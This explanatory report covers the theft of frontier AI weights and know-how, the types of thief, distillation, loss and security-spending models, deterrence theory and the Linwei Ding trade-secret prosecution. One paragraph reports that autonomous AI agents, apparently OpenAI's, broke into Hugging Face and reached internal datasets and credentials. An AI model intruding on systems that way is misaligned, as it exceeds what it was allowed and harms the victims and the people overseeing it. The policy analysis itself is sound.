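# Responding to theft of frontier AI models and know-how: penalties and security

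## What can be stolen, by whom, and how governments can respond

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A small number of companies build them at great expense, and many keep their models on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Theft of such a model, or of the knowledge needed to build one, would once have been a commercial matter, but governments now take an interest because they expect the most capable models to affect national security. Broadly, they can respond by punishing thieves and by making theft harder. How well each response works depends on what the thief takes and who the thief is.

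### Weights, know-how and outputs

The most valuable single item a thief can take is the file of model weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that a model learns in training and that encode its capabilities. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without the developer being able to monitor it. They can also remove its safeguards, as users already do with models whose weights are public, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

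Model weights are worth stealing because running a model takes far fewer resources than training one. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) lists only two other things a thief needs, which are computing power and the architecture (the model's structure before training begins). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At those prices, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old and today's models cost different amounts, but there is still a large gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of using it.

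The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so copying them out of a data centre takes time and leaves traces that someone monitoring the network could detect. Breaking into a computer to copy a file is a crime in most countries, and US prosecutors can charge either an intruder or a disloyal employee with theft of trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, so a developer that fails to protect its weights weakens its own case in court.

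The second target is know-how, meaning the methods, code, designs and experience that people need to build and run frontier models. Some of it is written down, and some is only in people's heads. RAND points out that an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and that many more employees need to know the architecture than need to read the weights. Know-how is harder to use than weights because it requires a capable team, data and a great many chips. But it may stay useful for longer, since a good training method can be reused in later models, while a stolen model becomes outdated as better ones appear.

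Whether taking know-how is a crime depends on the form it takes. Copying confidential files is a familiar kind of trade-secret case, and US prosecutors brought one against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. An engineer who changes employer and brings along general skill and experience has usually done nothing illegal. Much of what people remember from their work falls between these two cases, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove what moved from one company to the other.

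A rival can also copy some of a model's capabilities without taking anything from inside the company, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. The dispute is over distillation that uses false accounts and breaks the provider's terms. The US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The copier needs its own model to train and gets an imitation rather than the original.

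Distillation looks much like ordinary use. In one campaign against OpenAI in July 2026, more than 4,000 users sent some 16,000 suspicious requests over two days, or about four each. They broke no encryption and entered no database, according to a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер, *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). The law is therefore much less clear on distillation than on the theft of a file. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calls distillation theft in a remark quoted by Just Security. The Just Security article itself proposes that the US government draw on several existing legal powers, in stages, which suggests that no single offence plainly covers distillation.

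### Four kinds of thief

The people and organisations that might want these things differ most in how far a court can reach them.

| Thief | What it wants | What it can do | Can a court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider acting for personal gain | Money, a better job, a company of their own | Copy documents and code through authorised access; remember designs; copy weights where the developer lets many staff read the file | Yes, if police act before the insider leaves the country; afterwards only by extradition |
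| Rival company | To catch up faster or more cheaply | Hire the developer's staff, buy from insiders, distil through the developer's public service | Yes, if it is in the same country. Abroad seldom, though it may have assets, customers or suppliers within reach |
| State intelligence service | Military and economic advantage | All of the above, plus long and patient intrusions, pressure on employees, and tampering with suppliers | Hardly ever: its officers stay at home or have diplomatic protection |
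| Criminal group | Money, from resale, extortion or free use of models | Steal passwords and keys, break in through weak suppliers, sell what it finds | Sometimes, if police can identify the members and a country where they live or travel will arrest them |

A single theft can involve more than one of these types of thief. An intelligence service may pay an insider to steal, in which case jailing the insider does not punish the service. A company may also receive files that a state's hackers took.

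States are the most capable of the four. RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank a developer's defences by the strongest attacker they can probably withstand, and the top of the scale exists because of states. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first for importance. Gekker and colleagues also argue that no company can handle state threats alone. Several of them, as they disclose, work for firms that sell AI security services and stand to gain if governments agree, but few companies in any industry expect to hold off a determined foreign intelligence service by themselves.

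So far, criminal groups have shown more interest in stealing access to models than in stealing the models themselves. In October 2026 intruders broke into Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators traced the first intrusion to a well-known group that works for money. Such groups steal the credentials that let a customer use a model, then resell the access while the customer pays. Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Some groups only break in and let others sell the access. A stolen model is harder to profit from because it is a file of several terabytes that runs only on expensive chips,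 though a gang that obtained one could look for a buyer with the chips.

### Penalties and security

A penalty is any consequence that a government or court imposes after a theft, such as prison, a fine, a sanction or a trade restriction. Security is any measure taken beforehand to make theft harder, slower or easier to detect.

Penalties and security can both deter theft. Penalties deter by threatening consequences afterwards (deterrence by punishment), and security deters by making theft unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). The distinction comes from Cold War writing on nuclear strategy. For example, a thief may leave a bicycle alone because the local police catch and fine bicycle thieves, or because its lock would take ten minutes to cut. Unlike the fine, the lock may also stop a reckless thief who tries anyway.

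A simple inequality puts the two side by side. Let *G* be what the theft is worth to the thief, *s* the chance that it succeeds, *C* the cost of trying, *P* the penalty and *q* the chance of suffering it. A thief who weighs these things goes ahead when

*sG* > *C* + *qP*

Security lowers *s* and raises *C*. Legislators can raise *P* by writing longer sentences, but the deterrent effect depends on *P* multiplied by *q*. For an intelligence officer who never leaves home, the chance of prison is close to zero, so doubling the sentence has almost no effect. Trade restrictions on the officer's country can still deter theft, because its government cannot avoid them by keeping its staff at home. An insider who works under their own name within reach of the courts faces a much higher *q*. Some security measures also raise *q*. For example, a log of who opened which file helps to stop a theft in progress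 and later serves as evidence.

Deterrence depends on the thief's own estimate of these quantities, and people who expect never to be caught will discount any sentence. The inequality also leaves out what happens after a deterrent fails. Police can return a stolen bicycle, but if they seize a laptop with a stolen model on it, they cannot know that no other copy exists, and a thief abroad will not hand over the laptop. Punishment after a theft of weights can discourage the next thief and perhaps limit what this one earns, but it does not make the weights secret again.

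### The public record of stolen weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also noted other kinds of breach at AI companies, and that security varies between them.

The closest public case since then appears to be the one at Fireworks. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said on 9 November 2026 that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's reading of the company's notices, describes the last item as incomplete model weights. "Incomplete" could mean half-trained models or fragments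 of files. Fireworks runs open models, which its customers can adapt, so the intruders most likely reached customers' own versions of models that anyone can download. Neither account mentions the weights of a leading developer's closed model. The case shows that criminals can get at weights, but it is far from a confirmed theft of a frontier model.

In July 2026, a system of autonomous AI agents, which CBS News identifies as OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. This intruder fits none of the four kinds of thief. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with its public models.

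RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Meta had shared its weights with approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on a public forum. One careless or disobedient person who already has the file can cause such a leak without a break-in. Know-how can also leak by mistake. Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 files of source code for about three hours, according to Value The Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, a secondhand account that draws on *Fortune*'s reporting.

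Other developers publish their weights on purpose. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has done so with Kimi K3, which it describes as close to the best closed models on some tasks. RAND observes that once a developer has released a model's weights, guarding particular copies of them has no value. Theft is therefore a concern only for models whose weights the developers intend to keep private.

For those models, the lack of recorded thefts is weak evidence of safety, because copying leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. The first investigation can also be wrong. In October, Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models. About a month later, after an outside investigation, it reported the incomplete weights. Uber, one of the affected customers, said that the intruder used Fireworks' valid credentials and that Uber's own alerts never went off.

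A company that discovers a theft may have little reason to announce it, because investors and customers would take the news badly. Uber notified US state authorities because the intruder had read drivers' licence data. American breach laws mostly apply to personal data of that kind, and model weights are not personal data. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked trusted channels for sharing incident reports as the second most important thing the field still has to build.

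How strongly public silence counts as evidence against a theft depends on how likely a theft would be to come to light. If a theft would by now be public with probability *d*, silence multiplies the odds that one has happened by 1 − *d*. Someone who began at even odds should come down to about 9 per cent if *d* is 0.9, but only to 44 per cent if *d* is 0.2. Nobody has measured *d*, and it must differ from thief to thief. Thefts by criminals tend to surface because criminals have to advertise or make threats to be paid. An intelligence service that wants to use a model has every reason to say nothing, and a rival service that notices may also keep quiet to protect its sources. The silence so far is therefore some evidence against large thefts by criminals, but very little evidence against thefts by states.

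## Estimating the loss and how much prevention it justifies

There is no confirmed theft of a frontier model, so the loss from one has to be estimated from several factors: the cost of developing what the thief took, the lead the developer loses, how long that lead would have lasted, whether the thief can use what was stolen, and the harm to everyone else. The estimate helps to decide how much to spend on prevention.

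### Stolen weights

Development cost is the easiest figure to find, but it is a poor measure of the loss. The developer still has its weights after a thief copies them, and it would have spent the training money anyway. Development cost is closer to what the thief saves, though that figure depends on which expenses are counted. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and experiments. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting know-how (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites analysts who put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times as much. US courts face a similar choice when they calculate loss for sentencing.

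The developer's own loss comes mainly from losing part of its lead. A thief who sells access to the stolen model, or builds products on it, can take customers for as long as the model is better than anything those customers could get elsewhere. A rough estimate of the loss is the monthly profit lost multiplied by the number of months the loss continues.

Open models limit how many months a stolen model stays valuable. Once someone publishes weights as good as the stolen ones, anyone can download them, and the stolen copy is no longer worth much. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of capability. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5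 and GPT-5.5. An earlier measurement gave three months and 7 points, so the gap has recently widened slightly.

Open models may trail the frontier by more than four months on some of the skills that thieves want most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside companies that host open models badly. A thief who copies a model before its release also gains the months until that release.

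But customers do not always need the best model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that recent open models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Customers who need only those tasks done would gain little by using a stolen model instead, even in its first month.

These figures allow a rough check on any claimed loss. A loss of $2 billion over four months averages $500 million a month, or about 9 per cent of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. A theft could cause a loss that large only if the thief won over a great many customers.

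The thief would need many chips to serve that many customers. A criminal group with some rented servers could run the model for itself but could not compete with the developer. A large technology company could compete, unless export controls or shortages kept it from getting the chips. An intelligence service may not want customers and might need only enough chips to search foreign software for weaknesses. A shortage of chips therefore reduces the developer's commercial loss more than it reduces the harm to others.

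Much of that harm would come from misuse once the thief has removed the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also report growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks.

An estimate of the loss should count only the harm beyond what an attacker could do with the open models available at the time. In cyber security, a theft might give attackers a head start of six or seven months, which defenders would otherwise have used to find and repair weaknesses. For rare disasters, the expected loss is a small probability multiplied by a very large cost. A theft that adds a 1 per cent chance of an attack costing $1 trillion adds $10 billion to the expected loss, while a 0.1 per cent chance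 adds $1 billion. We have no data to determine which probability is closer to the truth.

### Stolen know-how

Someone who steals know-how can use it to make their own models better or cheaper, but does not get a working model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year.

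The figure gives a rough estimate of what it costs to be behind. A company whose methods are eight months behind the leader's needs about twice as much computing power to get the same result. At one year it needs about 2.8 times as much, and at two years about eight times as much. Suppose a rival one year behind plans a $1 billion training run. With the leader's methods, it could train an equally good model for about $350 million and save $650 million, or spend the full $1 billion and train a better one.

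The rival saves again on every later training run until it would have found the methods itself or read about them. If it is short of chips, the benefit may be greater than the money saved, because it may be unable to buy more chips at any price. With better methods, its existing chips can do work that would otherwise take almost three times as many.

One theft would rarely be worth a whole year of progress, though. The trend includes published methods, which a rival could read for free, and combines a few large advances with many small ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods give an advantage for weeks and others for years. Their example of a valuable one is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards.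 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief who lacks the means to follow a stolen training recipe could still sell it to someone who can. They do not try to estimate the loss from any particular theft.

### What East Germany gained from espionage

The best measurement of what a state gains by stealing technology comes from East Germany. Its security ministry, the Stasi, ran informants in West German companies and universities, and its database of what they sent survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, *American Economic Review*, 2020) used the database to estimate what the information was worth.

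The working-paper version, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes the method in detail. The database lists the date, source and keywords for each of 189,725 pieces of information. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match the information to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could match concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They then estimated each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

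For each industry, they compared the amount of stolen information East Germany received over three years with the change in its productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They allowed for differences in patenting and the initial size of the gap. East Germany tended to gain ground on the West in industries where it had received more stolen information.

The original estimate could be misleading if the Stasi had targeted industries that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made two more estimates, one based on informants already in place in 1970 and the other on productive informants who later stopped reporting. Both gave larger effects than the original. They also found that the stolen information did not predict changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had not received it.

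The published study concludes that, without the espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 2017 working paper estimated that espionage had reduced a productivity gap of 189 per cent by 6.3 percentage points, or only about 2 per cent on the scale used for the published figure. The American technology-policy think tank ITIF (2020) quotes 10.3 per cent from another 2017 version, along with a return of more than 500 to 1 on a programme costing €11 million.

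The East German study is of limited use for estimating the loss from an AI theft, because it measures the thief's gain. The working paper found no effect on productivity growth in West German industry, whose companies competed little with East German ones. AI developers often compete for the same customers, so a thief's gain is more likely to be the victim's loss. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes a 2018 report that relied heavily on the East German study to claim that cybertheft costs the European Union up to €60 billion in growth. The study is weak support for that estimate because East Germany had a planned economy and was under a trade embargo.

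East Germany also received a steady flow of information for two decades, in industries where a good process could stay useful for years, whereas a stolen AI model may be out of date in months. Its engineers could use what arrived and read the language it was written in. The Soviet Union had more trouble absorbing stolen technology, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017). Even in East Germany, espionage tended to displace the country's own research, which offset part of the gain. But the finding about industries near the frontier probably does apply to AI. A rival that is nearly able to build a frontier model can do more with stolen know-how than one that is far behind.

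### Who bears the loss

The developer bears only some of the damage from a theft, such as lost profit, the cost of an investigation and harm to its reputation. The rest, called the external loss, falls on others. It includes harm to victims of attacks made with the stolen model and the military or economic advantage that the developer's country loses.

Some of the effects on others may be good. Customers pay less if a second supplier appears, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether the spread of general improvements in AI is good or bad for society. The external loss should be net of such benefits, though a government may give little weight to those that go to a foreign rival.

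A developer pays the full cost of its security but receives only part of the benefit, so it will spend too little if it considers only its own loss. It also cannot lose more than it is worth, so once its potential loss reaches that limit, greater harm to others gives it no further reason to protect itself. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in security measures that companies cannot justify commercially, and legal duties could serve the same purpose.

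### The Gordon-Loeb model

A widely cited model of how much to spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Let *t* be the chance that someone attempts a theft, *v* the chance that the attempt succeeds with existing security, and *λ* the loss if it does. Gordon and Loeb write *L* for *tλ*, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the developer spends a further amount *z* on security, an attempt succeeds with the lower probability *S*(*z*, *v*). The net benefit of spending *z* is

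[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*

The net benefit of security spending is the reduction in expected loss minus the cost of the security. The developer should keep spending until one more dollar of security reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Where that point lies depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely. They then study two families of breach function:

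*S* = *v*/(*αz* + 1)ᵝ and *S* = *v*ᵅᶻ⁺¹

Here *α* and *β* describe how effective the spending is. For both families, the best amount to spend is provably never more than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the expected loss.

The second family shows where the number comes from. In it, each dollar spent on security removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, *k* = −*α* ln *v*. If *kvL* is greater than 1, the best amount to spend is ln(*kvL*)/*k*. Otherwise, the first dollar saves at most a dollar, and the developer should spend nothing. If *x* = *kvL*, the best amount as a share of the expected loss is ln(*x*)/*x*, which peaks at 1/e when *x* equals e. The share is highest when security is moderately effective, because very effective security requires little spending and very ineffective security is not worth buying.

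For example, if a model has a 10 per cent chance of being stolen, with a private loss of $2 billion and an external loss of $20 billion, the developer's expected loss is $200 million and its ceiling is about $74 million. If the external loss is included, the expected loss is $2.2 billion and the ceiling is about $809 million.

These are ceilings, and the right amount may be much lower, depending on how effective security is. The table uses the second family with two values of *k*, one for cheap security and one for expensive security.

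| How effective security is | Developer counts only its own loss | Someone counts all losses |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap: $51 million halves the chance of theft | Spends $74 million; 3.7% chance of theft remains | Spends $250 million; 0.3% remains |
| Expensive: $561 million halves the chance of theft | Spends nothing; 10% remains | Spends $809 million; 3.7% remains |

When security is cheap, the developer spends $176 million less than would be best for society, and spending that amount would prevent about $736 million of expected loss. When security is expensive, the developer has no commercial reason to buy any, although spending $809 million would prevent about $1.39 billion of expected loss to society. Underinvestment is therefore likely to be most serious for the most expensive protections, such as those meant to stop a foreign intelligence service.

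Gordon and Loeb also found that the best amount to spend on protection can fall when something is very hard to protect. With their second family, it can be sensible to spend nothing on a secret that is almost certain to leak. Their example is a company's plan to sell part of its business, which so many people know about that keeping it secret would cost too much. Some know-how may be similar if hundreds of engineers need it every day.

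### How far to trust the ceiling

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 per cent limit would hold for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Later researchers showed that it does not, by constructing a function that meets them and justifies spending up to half the expected loss. With slightly looser assumptions, they found functions that justify spending almost all of it.

Suppose the expected loss is $200 million and a $150 million programme would remove the risk in equal steps. Each $1 million spent reduces the expected loss by about $1.33 million, so it makes sense to finish the programme even though it costs 75 per cent of the expected loss. The 37 per cent limit is certain to hold if the share of the remaining risk that each dollar removes stays the same or falls, but in this example that share rises. Security against a capable attacker may not meet the condition either,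 because an attacker who finds nine of ten routes closed can use the tenth, and most of the benefit may come from closing the last one.

Large one-off costs, such as a new secure facility, also raise the limit. In the two families that Gordon and Loeb studied, a fixed cost of $50 million would add 25 percentage points to the share of a $200 million expected loss worth spending, if the investment were still worthwhile.

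Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a decision-maker who treats a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $200 million. Most governments would pay more than $200 million to avoid that risk, so they might reasonably spend more than the model's optimal amount. The model also treats the chance of an attempted theft, *t*, as fixed. A single company may have little influence over *t*, but a government can reduce it by deterring thieves.

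In the example, the ceiling for all losses is most sensitive to the external loss. If the private loss were $1 billion instead of $2 billion, the ceiling would fall only from $809 million to $773 million. If the external loss were $2 billion instead of $20 billion, the ceiling would fall to $147 million, and at $200 billion it would rise to $7.4 billion. The chance of theft is also unknown, and the ceiling moves in proportion to it, but from 10 per cent it can rise no more than tenfold. The external loss has no such limit, and most of its estimate may rest on a guess about the chance of a rare disaster. Anyone judging a security budget should therefore ask first which external losses it includes and how they were estimated.

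## Prosecuting the people who take secrets

A government can make attempted thefts less likely by prosecuting the people who steal. The threat of prosecution matters most to insiders, because courts can usually reach them.

### The deterrence condition

The standard account of how punishment deters comes from the economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Becker treated crime as a choice between uncertain outcomes. In the simplest version, a thief holds back when the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity exceeds the expected gain. In the symbols used earlier, the condition is

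*qP* > *sG*

The cost of trying, *C*, drops out because an insider who can already open the files pays almost nothing to copy them.

Under this condition, doubling the penalty should deter theft exactly as well as doubling the chance of conviction. Suppose an engineer expects to gain $1 million from stolen files, would pay $250,000 to avoid each year in prison, and faces a 30 per cent chance of a four-year sentence. The expected penalty is $300,000. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction raises it to $600,000, which is still less than the expected gain, so the engineer steals the files in both cases.

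But an engineer convicted of stealing secrets will also struggle to find another job in the industry, however short the prison sentence. If that loss amounts to another $1 million, the two policies are no longer equivalent.

| | Chance of conviction | Cost of a conviction | Expected penalty | Engineer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30% | $2 million | $600,000 | Steals |
| Sentence doubled to eight years | 30% | $3 million | $900,000 | Steals |
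| Chance of conviction doubled | 60% | $2 million | $1.2 million | Holds back |

Doubling the chance of conviction raises the expected penalty more than doubling the sentence does, because conviction brings other penalties besides prison. A longer sentence also adds its extra years at the end, and people tend to give less weight to punishment that is further away. For someone who discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, eight years in prison weighs about 1.7 times as much as four.

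Becker showed that people who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to harsher punishment, while the opposite is true of people who dislike risk. Nobody knows which group engineers who steal secrets belong to, though their thefts show that they are willing to take a large risk.

### Certainty and severity in practice

In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed several decades of research and found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Lengthening sentences that were already long had at best a modest effect. One study he discusses looked at young people in Florida, who face much harsher punishment for the same offence once they turn 18. Arrests hardly changed at that age, though they should have dropped sharply if severity deterred strongly.

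Nagin also pointed out that "certainty" covers several steps, which are detecting the crime, identifying the offender, bringing charges, and convicting. Most of the good evidence concerns the chance of being caught, and there is much less on the effect of convicting a larger share of the people arrested.

Suppose an employer detects 20 per cent of insider thefts while the thief is still in the country, prosecutors charge 80 per cent of those thieves, and they win 90 per cent of the cases. A thief's chance of punishment is then about 14 per cent. If prosecutors won every case, it would rise only to 16 per cent, whereas doubling the rate of detection would raise it to 29 per cent. At 14 per cent, the engineer in the example would have to expect a sentence of about 24 years for the risk to outweigh a $1 million gain.

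The research Nagin reviewed is mostly about burglary, violence, drink-driving and similar crimes. Engineers who steal secrets are older than most burglars, plan over months and have more to lose, so they may think more about the sentence they could face. They may also think they are too clever to get caught.

No study appears to have measured whether prosecuting trade-secret thieves reduces theft. Such a study would be hard to carry out because nobody can count undetected thefts. A rise in prosecutions could mean that theft is more common or that companies are better at detecting it, and a fall is just as ambiguous. The claim that these prosecutions deter theft therefore relies on Becker's logic and on evidence from other crimes.

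### What US prosecutors have to prove

The US Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences, and most prosecutions for stealing AI secrets are likely to use one or both. Both offences cover, among other acts, taking, copying, downloading, uploading or sending a trade secret without authorisation, and receiving or possessing one knowing it was stolen. They also cover attempts and conspiracies. A thief can commit either offence without using the secret or showing it to anyone.

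They differ mainly in what the thief must have had in mind:

- **Theft of trade secrets** (section 1832 of title 18 of the US Code). The thief must intend to turn the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will suffer harm. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison, and a fine that is usually capped at $250,000.
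- **Economic espionage** (section 1831). The thief must intend or know that the offence will benefit a foreign government, a foreign agent or a "foreign instrumentality", which is an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. Prosecutors do not have to prove harm to the owner. An individual faces up to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million.

Organisations face larger fines. The maximum for economic espionage is $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organisation, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the organisation avoided. The maximum for ordinary theft is calculated the same way, but with $5 million in place of $10 million.

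Under both offences, prosecutors must also prove that the information was a trade secret, which includes showing that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it. The measures need not be perfect, but the defence can argue that they were not reasonable if a developer let most of its staff open a file or forgot to mark it confidential.

Other countries draw the lines differently, as the table of maximum penalties shows.

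| Country | Ordinary theft or disclosure | Theft with a foreign connection |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 years | 15 years, to benefit a foreign government |
| Taiwan | 5 years | 10 years, for use abroad or in China; 12 years (minimum 5) for giving "national core key technology" to a foreign or hostile power |
| South Korea | 10 years | 15 years, for use abroad; for leaking "national core technology" abroad, a minimum of 3 years and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won |
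| United Kingdom | No general offence of stealing trade secrets | 14 years, for a foreign power |
| Netherlands | 6 months, for an employee who reveals a company's secrets | 8 years, for espionage on behalf of a foreign power; 12 in the gravest cases |

In Britain, an engineer who takes secrets to a private rival may face only a civil claim, unless they also broke a law on computer misuse or fraud. Stealing secrets for a foreign power is a crime there even if the owner guarded them poorly, as long as someone could reasonably have expected them to be protected. Taiwan and South Korea both set minimum sentences for stealing technologies their governments have listed as vital, and Taiwanese prosecutors have used their version against people accused of taking secrets from the chipmaker TSMC.

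### How Linwei Ding took Google's files

The prosecution of Linwei Ding is the best test so far of the US offences in an AI case. Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link thousands of AI chips into one supercomputer. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, gives the fullest account, drawn largely from his trial.

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, exported the notes as PDF files, and uploaded the files to a personal Google account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022. That month, he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that soon offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) a month.

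By the end of that summer, Ding had uploaded nearly 600 documents. In August, the chairman asked whether Ding could tell the company's engineers about Google's internal library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential after they left the job. He was roughly right about the law, but he had already taken the documents by then.

NDTV Profit reports that, according to the indictments, the uploads continued until 2 May 2023. They came to 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, and prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The secrets listed in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* include the design of Google's own AI chips, the software that lets chips communicate and work together, and a network card built for Google's supercomputers. Ding took written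 know-how about the hardware and software used to train models, not the weights of a model.

Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. To get into MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds start-ups, he named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that prosecutors said he had created. Before the reference call, he downloaded a program that disguises the user's voice. While he was in China looking for investors, an intern swiped his badge at the office so that he would appear to be at work.

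Google's monitoring failed to detect almost all of this. Its software tracked about six million uploads and downloads a day from company devices. Copying text into Notes removed the authors' names and folder details that the software used to recognise sensitive files. Nobody at Google noticed that his laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening doors in California.

In early December 2023, Google noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, some with details of other employees, and suspected he might be planning to poach colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, said he had no other job. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and the investigator closed the case. Later that month, Ding downloaded the stolen documents to his own computer.

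In the last days of December, a tip from outside Google about a presentation he had given in Beijing exposed him. Google searched his logs properly only after the tip, 19 months after the first uploads, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents broke down his door the next morning. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

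If the tip had come ten days later, Ding would probably have been in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. His chance of prison would have been close to zero, whatever sentence the statute allowed. But prosecutors lost some evidence because of the haste. The judge later barred them from using what Ding told the agents that morning, because the agents had not read him his rights and he could reasonably have believed he was not free to leave.

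### Why the espionage convictions failed

Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. His lawyers disputed that the files were secret, arguing that large numbers of Google's staff and contractors could open many of them, as Infobae reports. An expert witness for the defence thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild Google's system from the 105 documents. The defence also told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

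On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted him on all 14 counts after about three hours of deliberation. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

In June, Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn Ding's theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. The separate question of whether he had also meant to benefit the Chinese government depended on dates.

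Prosecutors had plenty of evidence of Ding's dealings with the Chinese state, but nearly all of it came from the autumn of 2023, and the thefts they presented to the jury had ended that spring. In the autumn he met a state-owned enterprise and officials of a government technology zone, listed state-owned companies as prospective customers, and applied to a Shanghai government talent programme with a promise to help China build world-class computing. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer from what Ding did in September or October that he had the required intent in April.

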